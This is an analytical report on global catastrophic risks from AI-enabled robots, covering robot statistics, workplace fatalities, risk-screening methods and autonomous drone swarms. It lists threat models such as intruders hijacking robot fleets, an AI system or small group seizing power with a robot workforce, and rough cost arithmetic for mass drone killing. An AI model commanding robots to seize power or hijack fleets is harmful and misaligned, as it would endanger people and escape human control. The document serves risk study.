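# Global catastrophic risks from AI-enabled robots and how to prevent them

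## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what AI-enabled robots are

Global catastrophic risks from AI-enabled robots are risks that robots run by artificial intelligence could cause, or help to cause, serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. An AI-enabled robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world and whose actions come at least partly from a learned model, which is a program fitted to data instead of written line by line. Examples include self-driving taxis, some drones, and the humanoids that fold laundry in demonstration videos. The subject falls between robotics and the study of global catastrophes, two fields that have had little contact. Roboticists have worked on safety for decades, mostly to keep machines from injuring people nearby. Catastrophe researchers have studied pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids, and their work on AI has mainly concerned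 software. No robot has yet caused harm anywhere near a global scale, and whether robots could is an open question.

### How large a global catastrophe is

The term "global catastrophe" has no agreed boundary. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, gives a rough range. An event that killed ten thousand people or did ten billion dollars of damage, as a major earthquake might, would not qualify. One that killed ten million people or did ten trillion dollars of damage would, even if some region escaped unharmed. Bostrom and Ćirković left the range between these figures vague because they saw no need for an exact cut-off so early in the study of the subject. This report uses ten million deaths as its working threshold because it is easier to apply than the dollar figure.

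A more precise threshold would be hard to set, because the size of a harm depends on how it is measured. Money is a poor measure over time, since ten trillion dollars was roughly a sixth of the world's yearly output in 2008 and is less than a tenth of it now. The pace of the harm also matters. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year by the World Health Organization's estimate, which adds up to more than ten million in a decade, but hardly anyone counts them as a global catastrophe because the deaths are spread out and societies keep functioning. If robots killed people at a low, steady rate in every country, the deaths could cross the threshold without any one day looking like a disaster, and it would be unclear whether to call them a global catastrophe.

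An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 3 to 6 percent of everyone alive, far more than ten million people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because the world recovered. Humanity could also lose its prospects without mass death, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. This is one reason to consider robots, since they might one day do the work of soldiers and police officers, who can currently refuse orders.

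Nobody can run an experiment on harms of this size, and existential harms have no historical record. The available evidence is indirect, such as tests on single machines, accidents in other industries and engineering arguments about what would have to go wrong. It is enough to compare one danger with another, but much too limited to support a precise probability for any of them.

### Fixed programs and learned control

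The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, takes its definitions of industrial and service robots from the International Organization for Standardization. An industrial robot is an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, this is usually an arm that welds, paints or lifts. A service robot does useful tasks for people or equipment, at work or at home. The federation has its own criteria for humanoids, which its *Humanoid Robot Survey* lists as a human-like torso, arms, human-like perception, and either legs or wheels.

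These categories describe a robot's body and its job, but not how it decides what to do next, which matters most here. An engineer decides in advance what a classical industrial robot will do, either by guiding its arm through a series of positions or by writing them as code. The controller then repeats the series to within a fraction of a millimetre. If a part arrives crooked, the arm welds the wrong spot or stops. The program has faults like any other, but someone can read it and work out what the arm will do.

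Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the newer machines as combining the bodies of classical robots, which have little autonomy, with agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps and has some autonomy but usually no body. Perlo and colleagues concede that the name "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device to distinguish recent products from traditional robotics. The boundary is not sharp. A welding arm that uses a learned model only to find the seam, and then follows a fixed path along it, barely meets the definition of an AI-enabled robot.

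The clearest case is a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs movements. These models are developed from the large language models behind chatbots. A language model writes by repeatedly estimating which token, or small unit of text, is likely to come next. As Perlo and colleagues explain, a vision-language-action model controls a robot through the same kind of prediction. It converts the camera image and the instruction ("put the cup in the sink") into a sequence of tokens, then continues the sequence with tokens that represent movements.

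RT-2, a model Google DeepMind published in 2023, does this in a way that is easy to follow. A robot hand can move along three axes, turn about three, and open or close. RT-2 divides the range of each of these seven quantities into 256 numbered steps. If the hand can move ten centimetres along one axis between decisions, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. The model produces a number for each quantity, a conventional controller turns the numbers into motor commands, the camera takes another picture, and the cycle repeats, up to a few times a second. Some later models, such as π0 from the American company Physical Intelligence, generate a short stretch of continuous motion at once instead of using numbered steps.

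In either design, the model has learned a probability distribution, p(*a* | *o*, *l*), which gives the probability of each action *a* given the robot's observations *o* and the language instruction *l*. It learned this from recorded demonstrations, often of a person steering the robot by remote control, together with the text and images used to train the underlying language model. The robot can therefore attempt tasks that nobody programmed, on objects it has never encountered. But its behavior is not written out in code, so engineers have to test the robot to find out what it will do, and they cannot test everything. Its failures also differ from those of older robots, which tend to make the right movement at the wrong time or place. Perlo and colleagues describe models that misidentify an object in view and then produce a plausible but unsafe plan based on the mistake.

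### The machines in late 2026

Most robots in use are still of the older sort. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most deployed robots as single-purpose machines for repetitive tasks. The International Federation of Robotics put the world's stock of industrial robots in 2025 at a record 5 million, up 9 percent in a year and more than double the number seven years earlier (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, September 2026). Factories added over 600,000 in 2025, 59 percent of them in China. The federation also counted shipments of almost 250,000 professional service robots that year, a class led by machines that move goods. These totals don't separate robots with learned control from those with fixed programs, so they don't show how many are AI-enabled.

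Humanoids attract the most attention and have the least reliable numbers. Rachman and colleagues give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and about 82,000 projected for 2026, citing Yano Research, a Japanese market-research firm, for the projection. Even for 2025, which is over, estimates differ by a factor of nearly three. The federation's first humanoid count came to about 7,000 sold, excluding consumer and military models, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The market-research firm Omdia estimated that 13,000 were shipped, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026). Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* estimates that more than 20,000 were produced. The differences between sales, shipments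 and production must explain some of the gap.

Yano's projection of 82,000 for 2026 now looks too high. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. A Russian news report, Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), gives Counterpoint's later count of over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Makers would have to ship about 44,000 in the last quarter to reach 82,000, nearly three times the third-quarter figure, unless Yano counts machines that Counterpoint leaves out. Berg Insight, another research firm, forecast too few. It expected 16,000 for all of 2026, as I-Connect007 reported, but shipments had passed that number by midyear on Counterpoint's count. Shipments are growing very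 fast on all of these figures, but forecasts of millions or billions of humanoids deserve little weight when analysts differ fivefold over a single year.

Companies and laboratories are also buying humanoids largely to learn how to make them useful, so a robot that has shipped may not be doing practical work. Counterpoint Research attributed more than 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent, and warehousing and logistics took 5 percent. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that carmakers, who are among the early adopters, were running pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants". Interact Analysis found that production rose tenfold in 2025, while real-world use rose by about 10 percent.

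Robots are held back partly by mechanical limits. Rachman and colleagues report that robot hands remain far less dexterous than human ones, and that a strong wind can destabilise even an advanced humanoid. Reliability is the harder problem. In their example, a robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. If a chore takes fifty movements, each with an independent 99 percent chance of success, the robot finishes without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Robots also struggle in unfamiliar surroundings because developers train them partly in simulation, and behaviour learned there often fails to carry over to real floors, lighting and objects, a problem roboticists call the reality gap.

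None of these limits is obviously permanent. Perlo and colleagues mention robots that have completed half-marathons and unpacked groceries with little prior context. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said recently that three years ago he would not have expected robots in daily life within his lifetime, but now expects them in five to ten years. His new estimate should be treated with caution, because his company has a stake in the answer and because his view has changed so much in three years.

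### How robots entered the study of catastrophe

The best-known early warning is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000 by the computer engineer Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time. Joy named robotics, genetics and nanotechnology as the great dangers of the new century. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large protected facilities, but the new technologies might require only knowledge, which would put them within reach of small groups. They might also copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or malicious act could grow without further human effort. Joy concluded that people should give up some lines of research altogether. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied the same year that he had described technology as though no institutions would develop to steer it.

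Joy's first point has held up poorly for robots. Software spreads as knowledge, but a robot also needs motors, batteries, bearings and a factory to assemble them. Perhaps for that reason, later literature focused on software. Bostrom and Ćirković's volume has chapters on artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and totalitarianism but none on robotics. Later writers on AI risk often used robots as illustrations. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), for example, used an imaginary cleaning robot to discuss the goals of a learning system, and the robot's body hardly mattered. If a very capable AI could do its damage through computer networks and by persuading people, robots would be one of many tools available to it.

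As a result, few papers treat robots as a catastrophic risk in their own right. Perlo and colleagues call the risks of embodied AI "critically understudied and poorly understood", but their survey deals mainly with civilian uses. It focuses on injuries, privacy, jobs and trust, and mentions the possibility of a robot-assisted coup only in part of one sentence. The lack of research is weak evidence either way, since the danger may be small or both professions may have overlooked it.

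### Five routes to harm on a global scale

Some arithmetic helps to show where a danger could lie. For the world's 5 million industrial robots to kill ten million people directly, each would have to kill two, and most of them stand on a fixed base doing one job. The 82,000 humanoids of the Yano projection would have to kill about 120 people apiece. Ordinary accidents with today's machines will not add up to a global catastrophe, so any serious case for one needs something that multiplies the effect of a robot far beyond its own reach, or a very different number of robots. Five candidates are worth a close look:

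- Armed forces or other groups could use autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action, in such numbers that killing no longer depends on how many people are willing to do it.
- A single fault, bad update or intruder could disable or misdirect a whole fleet, meaning all the robots that share software, an operator or an update channel, at a moment when food, transport or power depended on it.
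- Robots could come to mine, manufacture and repair on their own account, so that a harmful population of machines could grow or keep going without human workers.
- A small group, or an AI system, in command of a large robot workforce or army could take and hold power without the cooperation that rulers have always needed from other people.
- Robotic laboratories, in which machines carry out experiments that software has planned, could make it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen or chemical agent.

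## Screening a robotic system for harm on a global scale

Robots have killed people at work in the United States since at least 1979. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths over those 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. At that rate, ten million deaths would take more than six million years.

### Deaths and injuries at work

Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the American government's research body for workplace safety. He used a national census of fatal work injuries, which officials compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other records. The census has no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written accounts for "robot", "cobot", "driverless", "exoskeleton" and similar words, then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. For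 example, he excluded cases where the account mentioned a robot only as part of the dead worker's usual duties.

He thinks he missed some deaths because his word list was limited and some accounts gave little detail. An earlier NIOSH count was higher, at 61 deaths for 1992–2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. The reason for the difference is unclear, but "robot" has no agreed definition, and applying a stricter one to the same accounts would lower the total. Both counts are far below the 5,283 fatal work injuries of all kinds in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024).

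The number stays small because of how these deaths happen. In 32 of Layne's 41 cases the robot hit someone while moving under its own power, and in 24 cases someone was doing maintenance on it, often clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Most of the robots were fixed in place. A robot arm like this can kill someone who steps within its reach, but the accident doesn't make robots in other factories more dangerous. Deaths also stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000.

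No newer national count of deaths seems to exist, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) still cites Layne's paper. OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a database kept by the federal workplace safety regulator, has later cases, including one from February 2024 in which a robot arm crushed an employee. The database is a poor basis for a total because a search for "robot" also returns an employee who died of natural causes.

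Newer studies of injuries have similar findings. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims to an insurer that covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. Only one led to death benefits, and 85 percent involved a week or less away from work. Yearly claims fell by 51 percent over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped, but Ohio also lost many factory jobs in those years, which would also reduce claims. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* covers 77 accidents in reports of severe injuries to American workers from 2015 to 2022, and *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019.

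These records all concern workers, and mostly older machines with fixed programs, so they leave out pedestrians hit by self-driving cars and soldiers killed by drones. *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) summarises Layne's figures under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record", and the word "traditional" is an important limit on that claim. But the recorded deaths are so far below a global catastrophe that better records would hardly narrow the gap. If robots killed a hundred times as many people worldwide as Layne found in American workplaces, ten million deaths would still take about 60,000 years. Robots could cause a catastrophe of that size only if one cause acted through a great many machines at once, or if the harm from a few machines spread far beyond them.

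### Five questions

A screen is a quick test that separates systems needing close study from those that ordinary safety engineering can handle. Shahar Avin and colleagues proposed a useful starting point in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018). As Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, summarise it, Avin's group sorted these risks by the critical systems they affect, the way the harm spreads, and the failures of prevention and mitigation that let it continue. For robots, the same concerns can be put as five questions:

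1. How many units can one decision or fault reach?
2. How much harm can each unit do before someone stops it?
3. How fast can someone stop it?
4. Can the people in danger defend themselves?
5. Can society recover afterwards?

How many robots to count together depends on what they share. Ten thousand robots from one maker may all take their software from a single server, while the same number from fifty makers may share only a camera supplier. Planned numbers matter more than current ones, because a company can change its update system far more easily before it has sold ten million robots than after.

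To cause harm on a global scale, a robotic system must be able to reach many people and seriously harm them. Makers have sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, and one bad update could affect a large share of them, but a vacuum cleaner can hardly kill anyone. A welding arm can easily kill, but only someone standing next to it.

Assessing whether a robot can be stopped requires care because the fault that makes it dangerous may also disable the means of stopping it. If an intruder controls the server that sends commands to a fleet, the intruder can block any stop command sent through it. A switch on the robot's back still works if someone can reach it. People also differ in how well they can protect themselves. A healthy adult can walk away from a slow robot and shut a door, but a patient whom a robot is lifting out of bed cannot.

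The direct death toll follows from a simple product:

deaths = units reached × share affected × deaths per affected unit

The last term combines the answers to the questions about harm, stopping and defence. It is roughly the number of people a unit would kill per hour if nobody resisted, times the hours until someone stops it, times the fraction of potential victims who fail to escape. The examples below are illustrations, not forecasts. The figure of 82,000 humanoids is Yano Research's projection for 2026.

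| Hypothetical event | Units reached | Share affected | Deaths per affected unit | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every projected humanoid kills one person | 82,000 | 100% | 1 | 82,000 |
| The same humanoids reach the threshold | 82,000 | 100% | about 122 | 10 million |
| A tenth of a far larger fleet kills one person each | 100 million | 10% | 1 | 10 million |
| One robotic laboratory helps to start a pandemic | 1 | 100% | 10 million | 10 million |

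The humanoids in the first row would cause less than 1 percent of the deaths needed for a global catastrophe. Suppose that a humanoid could attack one person an hour, which is a high estimate, and that half of its intended victims escaped. It would need 244 hours, or about ten days, to kill 122 people, and it would have to recharge many times without anyone cutting the power. By these estimates, a revolt or hijacking of today's humanoids would be a horrifying crime but not a global catastrophe.

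The other rows show how that conclusion could change. A fleet a thousand times larger needs only a little harm from each machine to reach a global scale. A laboratory robot needs no fleet because the pathogen spreads the harm, so the number of robots is a poor measure of some of the dangers.

The formula leaves out recovery because recovery comes after the direct deaths. If robots did most of a country's harvesting and then all stopped, nobody would die on the first day. The toll would depend on whether farmers still had older machines and workers who could use them. The formula would also give a low score to a group that used robots to seize power, since the group might kill relatively few people even if it ruled for centuries. For harms like these, the fifth question matters more than the other four combined.

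### Scattered faults and shared faults

The share of a fleet that one fault affects is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault, event or attacker makes many units fail together. The simplest way to calculate the frequency of such failures is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s for nuclear reactors.

Reactors have spare safety equipment, and assuming that the spares fail independently can underestimate how often they all fail together. The beta-factor model corrects this mistake. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in a million times. But a flood or a badly written maintenance manual could disable both. The model assigns a fraction of each pump's failures, β (beta), to causes that the pumps share.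 If β is 1 percent, both pumps fail about once in 91,000 times, eleven times as often as if their failures were independent.

The same reasoning works for a fleet. Let λ (lambda) be the rate of dangerous faults for each robot. The model splits it into scattered faults, which occur in each robot at a rate of (1 − β)λ, and shared faults, which strike every robot at once at a rate of βλ. Suppose that a fleet has a million robots running around the clock, that each has one dangerous fault per million hours, and that 1 percent of faults are shared. These are again illustrative numbers. Then:

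- Scattered faults in the whole fleet: 0.99 × (1 in a million per hour) × 1 million robots, or about one an hour.
- Fleet-wide faults: 0.01 × (1 in a million per hour), or one in 100 million hours, which is about once in 11,400 years.

Adding robots to a fleet does not make fleet-wide faults more frequent, because each of these faults is shared by every robot. But it increases the number of isolated accidents and the damage from each rare fleet-wide fault.

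Average deaths per year are a poor measure of this danger. If every fault killed one person, scattered faults would kill about 8,700 people a year. The fleet-wide fault would kill a million people at once, but averaged over 11,400 years, that is only 88 a year. A safety manager who ranked problems by average deaths would attribute 1 percent of the total to shared faults and work on the other 99 percent. This would be reasonable for most purposes, but it would neglect the faults that could cause a catastrophe.

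The 11,400-year figure is not reassuring, partly because it depends heavily on its inputs. If 10 percent of faults are shared, it falls to 1,140 years. If each robot also has a dangerous fault every 10,000 hours instead of every million, it falls to about 11 years. Better data could settle those inputs for motors and sensors, but the model has a deeper limitation. It assumes that faults arrive at random, at a steady rate per hour of use, which describes parts wearing out fairly well but is a poor description of design mistakes.

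A design error is present in every copy of a robot from the day it ships, and it causes harm when certain conditions occur. Some older computers, for example, store the time as a count of seconds that will overflow in January 2038. Robots that relied on such a clock could run for years without a fault and then all fail in the same second. A learned model is identical in every robot that uses it, so a scene that one robot misreads could mislead all of them. For software, the number of updates may be a better guide to risk than the number of hours. If a company updates its fleet every week and one update in 10,000 has a dangerous flaw that testing misses, the fleet gets a dangerous update about once every 190 years, sixty times as often as in the earlier calculation.

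The beta-factor model does not apply to attackers, who look for a flaw that all the robots share and choose when to use it. A flaw that would cause a failure by chance only once in ten thousand years is still useful to someone who can trigger it on purpose, perhaps during a war or a storm, when people most need the machines. Failure rates from normal operation therefore put no upper limit on what an attacker can do. The model can show that wear and random breakdowns are unlikely to cause a fleet-wide disaster, but it is unsuitable for assessing other causes.

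### Estimating events that have never happened

The absence of past catastrophes is weak evidence that new robots are safe. Carmakers began to use industrial robots in 1961, and no robot has caused a global catastrophe in the 65 years since. If the chance of one were 4.5 percent every year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. The record therefore rules out only very high annual probabilities, and only for machines quite unlike the new ones. Analysts have three main ways to learn more about the risk.

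To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, asking which events would have to occur together to cause it and which could each cause it alone. The analyst repeats this for each event until every branch ends in something with a known failure rate. Suppose a dangerous update reaches a whole fleet only if testing misses it (1 in 100 each year), a gradual release fails to catch it (1 in 10), and a limiter on each robot fails to keep its speed and force within safe bounds (1 in 100). Multiplying these made-up figures gives 1 in 100,000 a year. If the update can also overwrite the limiter, the limiter is no longer a separate safeguard, and the probability rises to 1 in 1,000 a year. Fault trees are very good at exposing such dependences once somebody has thought of them, but they leave out failures that nobody imagined. For learned models, many of the basic failure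 rates are also unknown.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control rather than of broken parts. In Leveson and John Thomas's handbook, the analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls the system, including the commands that go down and the information that comes back up. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why any of these might happen.

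System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can find dangers that arise even when every part of a system works as designed. For example, a storm warning might send every robot in a hospital back to its charger, blocking the emergency exit because the chargers line the corridor that leads to it. Barrett and colleagues argue that the ability to find such dangers makes STPA better suited to AI than older methods, which work best when systems behave predictably and do not learn. The analyst chooses which losses to consider, and these can be as large as economic collapse or human extinction.

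STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether one scenario should get more funding than another. It also depends on an accurate diagram of who controls what. Barrett and colleagues apply it to a single, simple control loop and leave systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, to later work. Their analysis would therefore not cover a fleet whose robots coordinate among themselves.

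### What 272 experts expected

Without data or a settled model, researchers can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to do this for AI. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

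The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk within their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would add "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

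Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems ranked highest, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21 percent and the centralisation of power at 18 percent. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10 percent and all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

The survey defined "catastrophic" as more than one million deaths (a tenth of the ten-million threshold), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. The financial threshold is low. Hurricane Katrina alone did damage on that scale, and $100 billion is a hundredth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković used as an example of a global catastrophe. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe in the survey's sense without expecting anyone to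 die, so the 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks is not the chance that they kill a million people, let alone ten million.

The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Some had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, but they used a far higher threshold of 800 million deaths, so the figures cannot be compared directly. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, which are the ones that matter for a global catastrophe. Their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

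Even the ranking offers little help in assessing robots. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from seven broad groups, such as misinformation, misuse and failures of AI systems, and none of the groups is about physical machines. Among the five risks the experts rated most severe, only the definition of "weapons and cyberattacks" mentions a kind of robot, lethal autonomous weapons. The category also covers malware and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 21 percent applies to autonomous weapons. The experts also rated agriculture and manufacturing among the less vulnerable parts of the economy, reasoning that they use less AI. That may have been fair in 2025, but the rating would need revisiting if farms and factories came to depend on robots with learned control.

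An analyst screening a real fleet would do best to start with STPA, because missing a scenario is a worse mistake than estimating its probability badly. The analyst can then use fault trees to test the scenarios whose parts have known failure rates. Expert judgement has to cover the rest, including how likely anyone is to attack the fleet. The experts should answer questions about particular machines and a stated number of deaths.

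## Autonomous weapons in large numbers

Small weapons need people to aim and fire them, so mass killing with them has usually required many people willing to kill. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, argues that these weapons would remove the need for so many people. If each weapon finds and attacks its own targets, a few people can launch any number of them, and the death toll depends on how many they can buy.

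Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that he was worried about small drones, which are cheap enough to buy by the thousand or the million, but not very worried about swarms of robotic tanks (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*). Walsh, Russell and Tegmark add in *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons* that an attacker could use such machines anonymously, which would make it hard to deter the attack by threatening retaliation.

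Autonomy could greatly reduce the number of people needed to carry out a mass killing with drones. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot can fly ten armed drones a day and that one drone in ten kills somebody. Killing ten million people in a hundred days would take 100 million drones and 100,000 pilots, each of whom would have to kill one person a day. Autonomous drones with the same success rate would be needed in the same number, but a much smaller group of people could move and launch them, and might never see a victim.

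How much autonomous weapons add to the risk of mass killing depends partly on whether a shortage of people willing to kill has held it back. In Rwanda in 1994, well over 100,000 people took part in killing at least half a million others in about a hundred days, mostly with simple weapons. In 2025 a United Nations commission concluded that Russian units flying human-piloted drones had deliberately hunted civilians around the Ukrainian city of Kherson. But soldiers have also refused to fire on crowds, and some governments have fallen as a result, so autonomous weapons would matter most to a ruler who could not count on soldiers to obey.

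*Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that a small-drone attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. He assumed that each drone would cost $100, that half would fail, and that delivering them would double the price. On the same assumptions, and if every casualty died, killing ten million people would take 20 million drones and cost $4 billion, less than the price of one new American aircraft carrier.

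### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Russell describes autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction, a term that usually covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The label has practical consequences. For example, the Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit but does not define the term. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a paper for a US Air Force research centre, examined whether the label fits.

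Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as a group of drones that share a goal and change their behaviour by communicating with one another. A hundred drones with a hundred pilots are not a swarm, however many people they kill. Since governments and scholars do not agree on what a weapon of mass destruction is, he asked why they treat some weapons differently from others, and found three reasons:

- **The amount of harm.** A swarm could pass any threshold if it were large enough and carried enough explosive.
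- **Moral objections.** Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons can hardly avoid killing civilians. A swarm whose operators choose each target can avoid it, but in Kallenborn's view a swarm that chooses for itself cannot yet do so reliably. It would have to tell a rifle from a rake, a farmer with a gun from a soldier, and a fighting soldier from a wounded one.
- **The way the weapon kills.** Disease, poison and radiation require special defences such as vaccines and gas masks. Drones kill with bullets and explosives, so they do not qualify on this ground.

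He concluded that a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction only if it is armed and fully autonomous, meaning that it moves and selects targets without human control. He illustrated the need for movement with an automatic gun turret on the Antarctic ice, which threatens nobody while it stays in place but could wander into a research station if it had wheels.

The moral part of this argument depends on how badly machines recognised people in 2020. If they became very good at it, a swarm might no longer count as indiscriminate, but it would be no less dangerous, because software that can identify civilians to spare them could also be used to kill them. Kallenborn warns that a government could use swarms for genocide by having them select victims by their appearance.

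His point about the amount of harm also isn't specific to autonomous weapons, since ten thousand crewed bombers would pass any threshold too. Autonomy matters because it reduces the number of people needed, which is Russell's argument. In a shorter piece for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn cites the 2,018 drones that the chipmaker Intel flew together in 2018 as evidence that scaling is easy. However, drones in light shows follow planned routes and don't come under fire.

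Kallenborn thinks swarms would be effective against crowds and infantry but would be a poor deterrent, because a threat works only if the other side believes it cannot stop the attack. Researchers at Bard College had counted 537 anti-drone systems on the market. Governments therefore have little reason to build swarms as a substitute for nuclear weapons, but they have strong reasons to buy drones for ordinary battles, and those drones could later be used for other purposes.

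### Scharre's objections and the reply

Russell's argument reached a large audience through *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, released in November 2017. In the film, terrorists get hold of tiny drones that armed forces built to recognise and kill individual people. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, replied the next month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

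Scharre accepted that the technology existed but, according to Mind Matters (2018), disputed four other assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences existed, that governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. He also thought terrorists already had access to the basic technology. This is consistent with his other points only if homemade drones are much less dangerous than military ones.

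In a January 2018 reply, Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark argued that a small number of people could launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of autonomous weapons, and that this follows logically from autonomy (quoted in bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances*, 2018). They also pointed out that a small anti-personnel drone, the American Switchblade, was already in mass production.

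The logical point is sound, but it concerns only how many people an attack requires, not how many drones exist or how many would get past the defences. The Switchblade was also a weak example, because an operator chooses its targets and the United States did not buy it to massacre civilians. In 2018 neither side had much evidence about what a country would do if it needed small armed drones in enormous numbers.

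### What the war in Ukraine has shown

By 2026 there was far more evidence about production. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expected Ukraine to make 8 to 9 million first-person-view drones in 2026 (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Pilots steer these small drones, many of which carry explosives, through an onboard camera.

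Both men have reason to make the effort sound impressive, but procurement has also grown quickly. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, cites a ministry statement that deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. (That is a rise of about 270 percent, not 370.)

These figures seriously weaken the argument that limited supply would keep such weapons scarce. Maas and colleagues made that argument in 2023, citing a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. They also cited a forecast that 9.6 million consumer drones would be sold worldwide in 2030. If Zelensky is right, one country at war already makes more drones than that in a year.

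Scharre's doubt about governments' intentions has held up better. Ukraine builds drones to stop an invasion, and most of them kill nobody. Outside estimates of total deaths in the war since 2022 are in the hundreds of thousands, a small fraction of one year's claimed drone production. Some drones are for reconnaissance or destroying vehicles, and many miss, crash or lose their signal. Aguirre's assumption that one in two drones would kill someone looks far too high for use against soldiers, though it could be more accurate for use against civilians without shelter or warning.

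Most of the drones still need a pilot, although that is changing. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a drone, used by dozens of Ukrainian units, with an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. If the pilot has already chosen the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. But Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes it, says the technology can also choose a target. The same drone might therefore be an autonomous weapon on some flights but not others, depending on its software and orders.

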